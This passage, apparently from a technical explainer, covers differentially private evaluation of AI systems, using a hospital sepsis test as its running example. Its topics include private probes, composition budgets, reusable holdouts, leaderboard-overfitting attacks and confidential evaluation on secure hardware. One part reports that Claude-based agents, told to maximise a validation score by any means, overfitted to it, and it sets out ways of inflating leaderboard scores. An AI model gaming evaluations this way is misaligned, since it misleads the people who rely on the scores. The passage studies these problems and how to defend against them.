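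For the number of distinct failure types, the specialised method of Knop and Steinke is again better. It chooses which items to count by matching each item to at most one person who contributed it, without giving anyone more items than a set cap. Standard algorithms can solve this matching problem in polynomial time. On a part of the TPC-H data with 194,000 distinct values, the method's average error was 1.0%, compared with 5.8% for the shifted inverse mechanism and 17.6% for Race-to-the-Top. A faster version assigns the items greedily in a single pass for each cap. In theory it can miss half of them, but its error in this test was 1.1%.

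### The smallest loss of a probe

The technique is better suited to a score that requires fitting a model. A probe, for example, is a small model that predicts some piece of information from another model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its sepsis system's activations reveal how much a patient drinks. It fits a linear probe with 100 coefficients to the patients' records and uses the smallest squared error possible with any choice of coefficients as the score. A low error means that the activations reveal a lot about patients' drinking.

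The smallest total error is monotone, but it has no useful sensitivity bound, since one patient with an absurd entry for weekly drinks can raise it enormously. Subsample-and-aggregate also fails, because a probe with 100 coefficients can fit the 62 records in a block perfectly, so every block has an error of zero, whatever the activations contain.

Let us measure the error in units in which the best linear prediction for the whole population has an average squared error of 1, and assume that the linear model is correct and its errors are normally distributed. A probe with 100 coefficients that we fit to m records then has an average error on those records of

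1 − 100/m.

That is 0.95 for all 2,000 records, 0.75 for 400, 0.5 for 200 and zero for 62. With p = 0.1 and 100 possible values, the middle entry of the median-of-quantiles list is about 0.37. The hospital knows that fitting 100 coefficients to 200 records halves the error, so it can double the published number to about 0.74. This is still too low, but if every block gave zero, no such correction would be possible. The median-of-quantiles method requires 234 million fits, which take 2.7 days at a millisecond each.

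Another alternative is Steinke and Steinke's method with triples of blocks, which would need only about 6,000 fits on about 175 records each and doesn't require monotonicity. If the hospital asks only whether the error exceeds a threshold, ordinary blocks are also usable. With two possible values and a 5% failure probability, they require 16 blocks of 125 records, and each block is large enough to fit 100 coefficients. Median-of-quantiles would answer the same question with 1.7 million fits on 200 records each, or 81 million on 400.

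Clipping can also work here if the hospital knows the scale of its data. Suppose it clips each patient's 100 activations to a total length of at most 10, clips the target to between −3 and 3, and allows only coefficient vectors of length at most 1. Each prediction is then at most 10 in size, each error at most 13, and each squared error at most 169. Replacing one record changes the total squared error of every allowed probe by at most 169, so the smallest total also changes by at most 169. The average is this total divided by 2,000, so it needs noise of scale 0.085, which is much less than the error of the median-of-quantiles answer.

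This result depends on choosing sensible limits. If the hospital cautiously allowed activations of length 100, the noise would have a scale of 5.3, more than five times the quantity it wants to measure. Limits that are too tight distort the fit. The hospital could instead cap each patient's squared error directly, say at 9, which would reduce the noise scale to 0.0045. But the capped total can have many local minima, and the sensitivity bound may not hold if the search misses the lowest one.

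Brown and colleagues mention another option for losses. The hospital can fit the probe with a private learning method and then measure its error, which takes few additional records. It can also measure the error on patients whose records it did not use for the fit, which is an advantage for an evaluation. However, the private fit needs enough data. Methods that add noise to a regression's summary matrices need on the order of d^1.5 records for d coefficients, or 1,000 for this probe, ignoring constants and the privacy parameters.

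The technique is most likely to help when nobody can set sensible limits, the program is a black box, and the hospital wants strong privacy on a larger dataset. Take 20,000 records and ε = 0.1, with 100 possible values as before. Subsample-and-aggregate needs about 300 blocks of about 65 records, so the probe again fits every block perfectly. Combining the blocks in threes provides enough records and requires about 4.5 million fits. But the hospital must then solve a version of the vertex cover problem, which may take far too long with 300 blocks. It cannot skip difficult cases or use an approximate answer, because the privacy proof relies on the exact size of the cover. Median-of-quantiles with p = 0.01 uses about 200 records per run and avoids this search, but it needs about 12 billion fits. At a millisecond per fit, that would take 100 processors about a day and a half.

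### Adding up stored results, or fitting again

The total computing time depends on the number of runs and the time each run takes. If the hospital has stored the system's result for every record, a run only adds up some of the stored numbers. The table below compares this case, at a billion additions per second, with a score that requires a new fit for each run, at one second per fit. It ignores the time for drawing the subsamples.

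| p | Runs | Adding up stored results | Fitting a model each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.3 million | under a second | 73 days |
| 0.1 | 234 million | 47 seconds | 7.4 years |
| 0.2 | 2.2 trillion | 10 days | 68,000 years |

Most evaluation scores of finished AI systems take little compute to calculate. They are also mostly counts and sums, for which Laplace noise and clipping already work well. The scores that might need the subsampling technique tend to take more compute, and a small linear probe is an exception only because a computer can fit it in about a millisecond. Retraining a neural network millions of times is not realistic, and the score of a retrained network is usually not monotone.

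### Private evaluation in practice

Noisy counts are enough to draw an ROC curve, which shows the share of true cases a system catches at each rate of false alarms. The hospital can sort its patients into 20 bins by the system's risk score, separately for those with and without sepsis. Replacing one record changes at most two of these 40 counts, by 1 each, so adding noise of scale 2 to every count gives ε = 1 for the whole table. The hospital can draw the curve from the noisy table without further privacy loss. If 400 of the 2,000 patients have sepsis, a point halfway along the bins is the sum of ten noisy counts. The noise in that sum has a standard deviation of about 9 patients, or 2.2 percentage points of the cases caught. The sampling error is 2 points when the system catches 80% of cases, so privacy adds noticeably more error here than it does to a single pass rate.

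Confidence intervals are harder to compute when there is no simple formula for the sampling error. In *Differentially Private Non-Parametric Confidence Intervals*, Ligett, Shenfeld and colleagues propose a general method that also uses random subsamples. They run an estimator on many subsamples, measure how much the results vary, and rescale this variation to the size of the full dataset. Unlike Brown and colleagues, they require an estimator that is already private, so each result is safe to release and the score need not be monotone. Privacy amplification from subsampling reduces the privacy loss of each release.

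Ligett and colleagues tested the method on the median of simulated, normally distributed data, with ε = 4, 200 subsamples and between 500 and 10,000 records. The private intervals were much wider than ordinary ones for small datasets and came close to them as the datasets grew. They contained the true median at least the intended 90% of the time. But ε = 4 is weak protection, since it allows one record to change the probability of a result by a factor of 55. For a pass rate at ε = 1, the method would add a lot of noise. Their rule for the subsample size gives 200 records from a dataset of 2,000. Under simple composition, each of the 200 runs would have an ε of about 0.05, which means noise of 10 percentage points in each result. Advanced composition would reduce this noise, but the hospital can get a better interval from one noisy pass rate and the usual formula.

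The largest applications so far concern how people use AI systems. *Urania*, a framework from Google, summarises chatbot conversations in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and another model converts the summary into a vector of numbers.
2. A private clustering algorithm finds the centres of groups of similar conversations, and each conversation joins the nearest centre.
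3. For every group whose noisy size is above a threshold, a language model picks up to five keywords per sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the framework adds noise to the keyword counts.
4. A language model writes a description of the group from the most frequent keywords alone.

The last step does not access the conversations, so it is post-processing and adds no privacy loss. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the clustering, the group sizes and the keywords. The ε for the keyword counts is added only once, however many groups there are, because each conversation belongs to only one group. This total assumes that the keyword list does not come from the private conversations. If it does, building the list privately adds to the total.

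Clio, an earlier system that summarises how people use Claude, instructs a language model to leave out personal details and releases only large groups. This can work well, but the protection depends on how well the model follows the instructions. Urania's guarantee holds whatever the model does with an individual conversation.

Google has since used the framework on real data. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people had asked Gemini to create or edit images. They sorted the conversations into about 800 groups, and a language model answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user had asked to remove an object. They report the share of "yes" answers for each group with at least 50 conversations, and give a total ε of at most 0.04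 for all the statistics.

Such a small ε is practical only with a lot of data. If the whole budget went to a single count, the noise would have a scale of 25 conversations, which is about 0.001% of 2.1 million but 1.25% of the hospital's 2,000 records and half of a group of 50. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also strengthened privacy by drawing their conversations at random from a larger collection. Several of them helped develop Urania, and they report that evaluators in its original tests preferred some of its summaries to non-private ones, and that an attack on it revealed little about which conversations were in the data.

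*SHIP* (2026) compares its method with five private summary methods that give strict differential privacy guarantees, including Urania. According to the paper, earlier work mostly builds a separate noisy histogram for each attribute, which can lose the relationships between attributes.

These studies describe what users ask for, but the same design could measure how well a system behaves. A language model could answer "Did the chatbot give dangerous advice?" for each conversation, and the evaluator would publish a noisy count of the "yes" answers. This requires one stored answer per conversation and no subsampling. As of December 2026, no published evaluation of an AI system appears to use subsampling quantiles.

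## What the guarantee covers across many releases and beyond the published score

A hospital usually publishes more than one score. It may test each new version of its sepsis system, compare several vendors' products and report results by ward, all on the same 2,000 patients. Each score uses up part of one privacy budget, which does not refill with time. Once the budget is gone, the hospital has to stop publishing or test on new patients.

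### Twenty scores from one budget

Suppose the hospital wants to publish the pass rates of 20 systems with a total of ε = 1. Under simple composition each score gets ε = 0.05, so its Laplace noise has a scale of 1 percentage point and a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The noise added almost no error to a single pass rate, but here it exceeds the 0.9-point sampling error from the choice of patients.

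Under advanced composition, the sharper rule for long series, k releases that are each ε₀-differentially private are together (ε, δ)-differentially private with

ε = ε₀ · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + k · ε₀ · (e^ε₀ − 1).

The main term grows with √k instead of k because the effects of the releases usually partly cancel. Some outputs are slightly more likely with a given patient in the data, and others without. The δ covers the rare series of releases in which the effects don't cancel. But for k = 20 and δ = one in a million, the square root is 23.5, so this rule gives a larger total than the 20 · ε₀ of simple composition. At a total of ε = 1, it starts to improve on simple composition at 30 scores.

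Noise from a normal distribution suits a list of scores better. For ε up to 1, a standard deviation of

σ = √(2 · ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ₂/ε

is enough, where Δ₂ is the furthest that one record can move the whole list, measured as a straight-line distance. One record moves each of k pass rates by at most 1/2,000, so Δ₂ is √k/2,000. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in each pass rate, in percentage points, for a total of ε = 1 and δ = one in a million.

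| Number of scores | Laplace noise, simple composition | Laplace noise, advanced composition | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 12 | 8.4 |

Dividing the budget harms the subsampling technique more, because the number of runs that Brown and colleagues' method requires grows exponentially with p/ε. For 100 possible values and a 5% chance of an inaccurate answer, reducing ε from 1 to 0.05 lengthens the list in median-of-quantiles from 32 entries to 610. With p = 0.05, each score would then take about 10⁴⁵ runs. Reducing p to 0.0025 would lower the number of runs to about 2 billion, but each run would use only about five patients.

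If the hospital only wants to name the system with the most passes, not release all 20 numbers, it can use the exponential mechanism once, with the whole budget. With at least 95% probability, the system it names is within 12 passes, or 0.6 points, of the best.

### Scores for separate groups of patients

Scores for groups that have no patients in common use much less of the privacy budget. Suppose the test set has 100 patients from each of 20 wards, and the hospital publishes a noisy number of passes for each ward. Removing one patient changes only one ward's count, so under addition and removal every ward can use the full ε = 1. Under replacement, two counts can change, as with the bins of the ROC curve, so each ward gets ε = 0.5. The noise then has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, less than the sampling error of 4 points for 100 patients.

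If the groups overlapped so much that one patient could be in all 20, each count would get only ε = 0.05 under simple composition, and the noise would have a scale of 20 patients in a group of 100. The total privacy loss depends on the largest number of groups that one patient can belong to. A hospital that reports results by ward, by sex and by age band places each patient in three groups, so the total loss is that of three scores (six under replacement), however many wards and age bands there are.

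Scores for different AI systems overlap completely because every system answers every record. Categories of conversations can also overlap when privacy has to cover a whole person. Someone who asked a chatbot about medication, diet and sleep is in all three categories, even though each conversation is in only one.

### When developers tune their systems to the scores

The composition rules hold even if the choice of the next system to test depends on earlier private scores. Vendors can therefore study their results, change their systems and submit again without weakening the patients' protection beyond the agreed total. But the scores may no longer reflect how well the systems would do on other patients.

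Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer and the hospital publishes exact scores. A vendor submits 500 systems that guess at random, each always giving the same patient the same answer. They all score about 50%, within a point or so. The vendor reverses the answers of every system that scored below 50%, then combines all 500 by majority vote. The combined system scores about 65% on the hospital's patients, but its answers are still guesses and would be right half the time on new patients. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) tested leaderboards with a practical attack designed to inflate scores in this way.

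An honest analyst can also overfit to held-out data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, and split them into equal training and test sets. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the test set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

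Private scores make this harder. A system can fit the peculiarities of a test set only if its design depends on the records in the set, and differential privacy limits how much the design can depend on each record. If the hospital adds normal noise to the 500 scores for a total of ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 5.9 points and hides most of the one-point differences that the vendor relied on. The same attack then reaches only about 53%.

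Dwork and colleagues also apply a general guarantee to records drawn independently from one distribution. If everything that developers have learned from the test set is ε-differentially private with ε ≤ τ, the pass rate of the system they choose differs from its rate in the population by τ or more with probability at most 6e^(−τ²n). For 2,000 patients and τ = 5 percentage points, this bound is about 4%. But the total ε can then be at most 0.05, far stricter than the ε = 1 that the hospital chose to protect its patients.

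#### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' main algorithm, Thresholdout, spends its budget only when a developer has overfitted. It needs a second set of cases, which the developer may study freely and whose records get no protection. For each system that the developer submits, the algorithm does the following:

1. Calculate the pass rate on the open cases and on the secret test set.
2. Check whether they differ by more than a threshold, with Laplace noise added to both the threshold and the comparison.
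3. If they don't, return the pass rate on the open cases, which the developer already knew.
4. If they do, return the pass rate on the test set plus Laplace noise of scale σ, and count this as one correction. After B corrections, stop answering.

The total privacy loss is ε = 2B/(σn). With 2,000 patients, σ equal to 1 percentage point, and ten corrections, ε is 1 however many systems the developer submits. The noise in the comparison is four times as large as σ, so the algorithm reliably detects only fairly large differences.

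If the records are independent, all answers are within a chosen error of the truth with high probability until the corrections run out. The number of records required grows only with the logarithm of the number of systems, but the constants are enormous. For 100 systems, ten corrections and an error of 5 points with 95% confidence, the proof requires about 55 million records. In the experiment with random labels, Dwork and colleagues used much less noise than the proof requires, and 10,000 test records were enough to prevent overfitting.

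#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's mechanism is for competitions, where participants mainly want to know the best score so far. It publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if a submission beats the previous best by more than that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With steps of 5 points there can be only about 20 improvements, so the leaderboard has relatively few possible histories, and the proof bounds the error for all of them at once.

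This guarantee covers only the best score and is weak for small test sets. For 100 submissions, 2,000 records and 95% confidence, the theorem limits the error to about 26 points even with the best choice of step. Lowering that limit to 5 points takes about 280,000 records. Blum and Hardt found only a small bias when they attacked the mechanism in practice, so the bound is probably very loose. A participant with several accounts gets more information than the rules intend. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of records needed to control the error then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

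The Ladder does not protect patients' privacy, because it adds no noise. Suppose the best score so far is 80% and the step is 1 point. The leaderboard changes if a new system passes on 1,621 of 2,000 records, which beats 81%, but not if it passes on 1,620. Someone who knows the other 1,999 results can then infer the last one from whether the leaderboard changes.

#### The stable median

In *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median*, Feldman and Steinke (2017) propose subsample-and-aggregate with a private median as the last step. If each block has t records, then with high probability every answer lies between the lower and upper quartiles of the statistic's distribution over fresh samples of t records.

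The number of blocks grows with the square root of the number of questions, up to logarithmic factors. For 20 questions with 100 possible answers each and 95% confidence, the method needs about 80 blocks, ignoring constants, which would leave the hospital about 25 patients per block. A second version only confirms or rejects the developer's own estimates. As with Thresholdout, the amount of data it needs depends mainly on how many estimates it rejects.

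Their proof relies on the answers changing little when someone replaces a whole block. Brown and colleagues' mechanisms guarantee this only when a single record is replaced. The mechanisms therefore protect patients even when one record can change the statistic without limit, but this proof does not show that they prevent overfitting to such a statistic.

### How far reuse has distorted real scores

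Ordinary development seems to cause much less overfitting than the attacks. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and language models and compared choosing their settings on separate validation data with choosing them directly on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated scores on all five benchmarks, but often by a small amount compared with other sources of randomness, such as the data split. Rankings barely changed as long as every model had the same advantage. However, each choice was among only 30 configurations, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of thousands of submissions.

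AI agents can now make those submissions. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let agents based on Claude develop models for eight tasks, telling them only whether each attempt beat the previous best. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. The one-bit feedback also has a tighter guarantee than the original Ladder. With 2,000 records, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, their formula bounds the error at 3.8 points for the first improvement and 7.4 points for the seventh, with 95% confidence overall. The feedback contains no noise, so it doesn't protect records either.

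When the agents instead had access to the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score by any means, that score was more than 10% better than the score on data they had never seen at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A hospital therefore has more reason to worry about a vendor that can see the test records than about one that sees a few scores.

Publishing many kinds of score also makes overfitting easier. The Ladder reveals information only when a system sets a new record, and more systems can do so when they are ranked on safety, cost and mixtures of the two. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the test set size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the square root of the number of submissions. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of systems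 that switched at random between two existing models. The attacker falsely came first in 95% of trials when the leaderboard showed results by task for every system that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, and in 49% when it showed only new overall records. They leave open how often this problem arises in normal development.

Even without any tuning, the winning system's score tends to be too high because it was chosen for being the highest. If 20 systems all have a true pass rate of 80% and their results are independent, the highest exact score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. Adding the normal noise from the table above for privacy increases this error to about 2.8 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes splitting the examples many times, so that the ones used to choose a system are separate from the ones used to score it. In a private evaluation, the scores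 on all those splits would have to share the privacy budget.

### Records that leave the hospital before any score exists

To test a system that runs on a vendor's computers, the hospital has to send the patients' records to the vendor. Adding noise to the published score doesn't keep those records private from the vendor. If the hospital makes a claim such as "ε = 1", it should say that the claim covers only what people can learn from the published score.

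*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that supports five ways to evaluate a model on a confidential test set. The times below are for 2,000 prompts of 100 tokens (word fragments) each, calculated from the paper's measurements of Llama2-7B, a small open model, on Nvidia H100 processors.

| Arrangement | Who can read the records | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor runs the model | hospital and vendor | depends on the vendor |
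| The hospital runs an open model | hospital only | 106 seconds |
| A third party runs the model | hospital and third party | 106 seconds |
| Secure hardware | hospital only | 107 seconds |
| Encrypted computation | hospital only | 6.8 hours |

Running the model where the data are is the simplest solution, but the vendor must be willing to hand over the model. Using a third party instead requires both sides to trust it.

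Secure hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, isolates a computation so that even the machine's owner cannot look inside. The vendor encrypts the model and the hospital encrypts the records. The hardware decrypts both internally, runs the test and releases only the result. Both sides must trust the hardware's manufacturer and the program that runs on it. Using secure hardware added about 1% to the computing time for Llama2-7B and 18% for a much smaller model.

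Encrypted computation removes the need to trust the hardware. In the version Rajore and colleagues used, the hospital's and the vendor's computers exchange messages that look random, and neither side learns anything except the result. The vendor must reveal the model's architecture, though not its weights, and the fastest protocols assume that both sides follow the rules. The test took about 230 times as long as an ordinary one. It would also exchange about 77 terabytes of data for the 2,000 prompts, so an evaluation with long medical records and a much larger model would take far longer and exchange far more data.

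Neither encryption nor secure hardware makes an exact score safe to release. The vendor supplies the model and can build chosen answers into it, as in the prime-number attack on log-loss described at the start. Even if the model ran inside secure hardware, a dishonest vendor could work out diagnoses from the exact result. Noise must therefore be added before the result is released. Encryption or secure hardware protects the records during the test, and differential privacy limits what the score reveals afterwards.

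### Protecting a record and keeping a benchmark secret

Evaluators keep test sets secret to prevent contamination as well as to protect patients. Contamination occurs when test questions enter a model's training data. The model can then memorise the answers, and its score no longer measures ability.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives recent evidence from four public base models (models not yet fine-tuned). The study gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and their official solutions, none of which were in its input. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did this for 9%. When the study counted every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's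 average fell by 1.5 points. This adjustment is harsh, since a model may be able to solve some of the problems it has memorised.

Differential privacy does not prevent contamination or correct for it. A model that has memorised the hospital's test would get a pass rate near 100%, and the Laplace mechanism would report that rate to within a fraction of a point. The guarantee also covers only one record at a time, and for all 2,000 together, group privacy gives ε = 2,000, which is no protection. Even if a benchmark stays secret, its exact scores can reveal one patient's result through a differencing attack.

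Testing a model over the internet can cause contamination, because the company that runs the model receives the questions. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 this way, exposing about 4.7 million examples from 263 benchmarks. Secure hardware and encrypted computation also prevent this kind of leak.

Another defence is to use each test only once. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, generate a new test from recent scientific articles every six months, keep it private until the evaluation and then publish it so that others can reproduce the results. A hospital cannot publish its patients' records, but it can retire them after one round. New patients have an unused privacy budget, and no vendor has tuned a system to their results. But each round then has fewer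 records. If the hospital divides its 2,000 patients among four rounds, the sampling error of a pass rate doubles from 0.9 to 1.8 points.

### Checking a noisy score

Readers cannot check a private score by repeating the calculation. They don't have the records, and even someone who had them would draw different noise. If the hospital published the noise, anyone could subtract it and recover the exact score. Outsiders can run the hospital's program on invented data, which tests the program but not how the hospital used it.

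This makes it easy for an evaluator to cheat. Suppose the true number of missed drug interactions is 37, and the hospital wants to publish a number below 30. It keeps drawing Laplace noise at ε = 1 until the result is low enough, which takes about 2,200 draws on average, or a fraction of a second. The published number will be about 29. If the true count were 40, the published number would still be about 29, after about 44,000 draws. As long as nobody learns how many draws it took, the patients are still well protected, but readers learn almost nothing about the system from the published number.

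Other ways of choosing which result to publish can also harm the patients. If the hospital draws 20 results and publishes the lowest, it will understate the count by about 3 on average, and the guarantee weakens from ε = 1 to ε = 20. The worst case occurs when all 20 draws are high, because a patient's effects on the draws then multiply. If average-of-quantiles returns no answer and the hospital tries again with a larger width α, both attempts count against the privacy budget, since the lack of an answer was also an output.

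An auditor with a duty of confidentiality could prevent this. Before the test, the hospital fixes the records, the program and all settings, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of them. The fingerprint must include a long secret random number, because otherwise an attacker who knew every other record could try possible values for the last one until the fingerprint matched. The hospital and the auditor then each contribute a random number to the seed that generates the noise. The hospital commits to its number before it sees the auditor's, so neither can steer the result. Afterwards the auditor repeats the calculation with the same seed, which must stay secret. The auditor can also check the quality of the records and their labels, which no outsider can judge from a score.

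Secure hardware can do part of this work by signing a statement that a particular program produced a particular score. But the hospital could run the program many times and publish only the signed score it liked best. The hardware would also have to number its runs or allow only one per test, so that readers could tell whether the hospital had discarded any results.
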